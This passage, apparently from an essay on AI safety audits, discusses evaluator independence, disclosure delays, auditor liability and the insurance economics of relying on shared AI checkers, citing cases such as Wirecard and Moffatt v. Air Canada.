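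Refusing payment removes only part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found. Anthropic still chose its auditor, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's conclusion about the warning threshold is some evidence that it wasn't lenient, though one unwelcome finding can't show what a stricter evaluator would have written. Under a closer equivalent of the Gujarat reform, a public body would assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on all AI companies and send a second team to recheck some of their work, including redacted passages. So few groups can do this work that there would be little scope for random assignment, but the company would no longer choose its evaluator.

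A confidential AI inspector could perhaps check the redactions by answering yes or no to whether each hidden passage contains something that would help a competitor. It would be less suited to METR's main question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a yes-or-no answer would hide that ambiguity.

OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security hole, and software companies have long had the same arrangement. It makes less sense for a finding about how fast a company is advancing, because there is no flaw to fix.

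### Who answers for a wrong opinion

Honest auditors with full access will still sometimes be wrong, and someone who relied on them may lose money or be hurt. Liability gives that person a chance of compensation. It also makes the auditor's opinion more believable, because readers know the auditor has something to lose. Regulators can also penalise auditors. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard, a trivial sum for a firm of that size, but also barred its German firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

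Standing behind an opinion has a price that doesn't depend on wages. Suppose one opinion in 1,000 is badly wrong, half of the wrong ones come to light, and each of those costs the auditor £1 million. The auditor then has to charge

0.001 × 0.5 × £1,000,000 = £500

per opinion to break even, even if the checking itself is free. AI can lower this charge by making the opinions more accurate. If it halves the number of bad ones, the charge falls to £250.

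Auditors usually pass much of this risk to insurers, who can price it well if they have a long record of claims and the claims don't all arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 audited companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of a £1 million loss from a fault that its auditor missed. The insurer expects ten claims a year, so it must charge each company £10,000 plus a share of its own costs. If the losses are unrelated, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the auditors rely on the same AI model, a single flaw in the model could lead to losses at every company. In the extreme case, the insurer would have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion of claims in the other, which few insurers could survive even though the average annual loss is the same.

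Insurers also lack records for new systems. If an AI checker has worked for 300 company-years without causing a claim, its annual claim rate could be anywhere from zero to 1% under the rule of three. The fair price of £1 million of cover for a year could be anywhere from almost nothing to £10,000. By the time the insurer has better data, the audit firm may have replaced the model. Insurers who can't estimate a risk may refuse to cover it, as many did with Britain's private building inspectors after the Grenfell fire.

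Insurers are good employers for auditors when they can price the risk. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s. If its inspector passes a cracked boiler that then explodes, the company pays for the damage, so it has a reason to hire strict inspectors. For many smaller risks, insurers rely on a questionnaire instead, mostly because sending an expert would cost too much. AI could let them read a client's maintenance logs or test its software before setting the premium.

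An AI system cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the company that uses it is the obvious party to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An AI's check can therefore carry legal weight if someone able to pay damages agrees to accept liability for it. This could be a professional who signs the opinion, as at KPMG, or the AI's developer, who could offer a warranty.

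A warranty may be enough when possible losses are small and easy to count, as with software that sorts invoices. A signature from someone who hasn't had time to examine the work would protect customers about as much as a warranty, since it adds another person to sue but no further judgement. When the question is whether a forecast is reasonable or a risk acceptable, readers want an opinion from someone who has thought about it and could lose their career for getting it wrong.

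No auditor could pay for the damage from the largest risks. A firm worth £50 million can't lose more than that, even if its mistake does £10 billion of damage, so a lawsuit could make it pay for at most 0.5% of the harm. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and if they missed a danger that led to a catastrophe, they could compensate almost none of the victims. They mainly risk losing their reputations.
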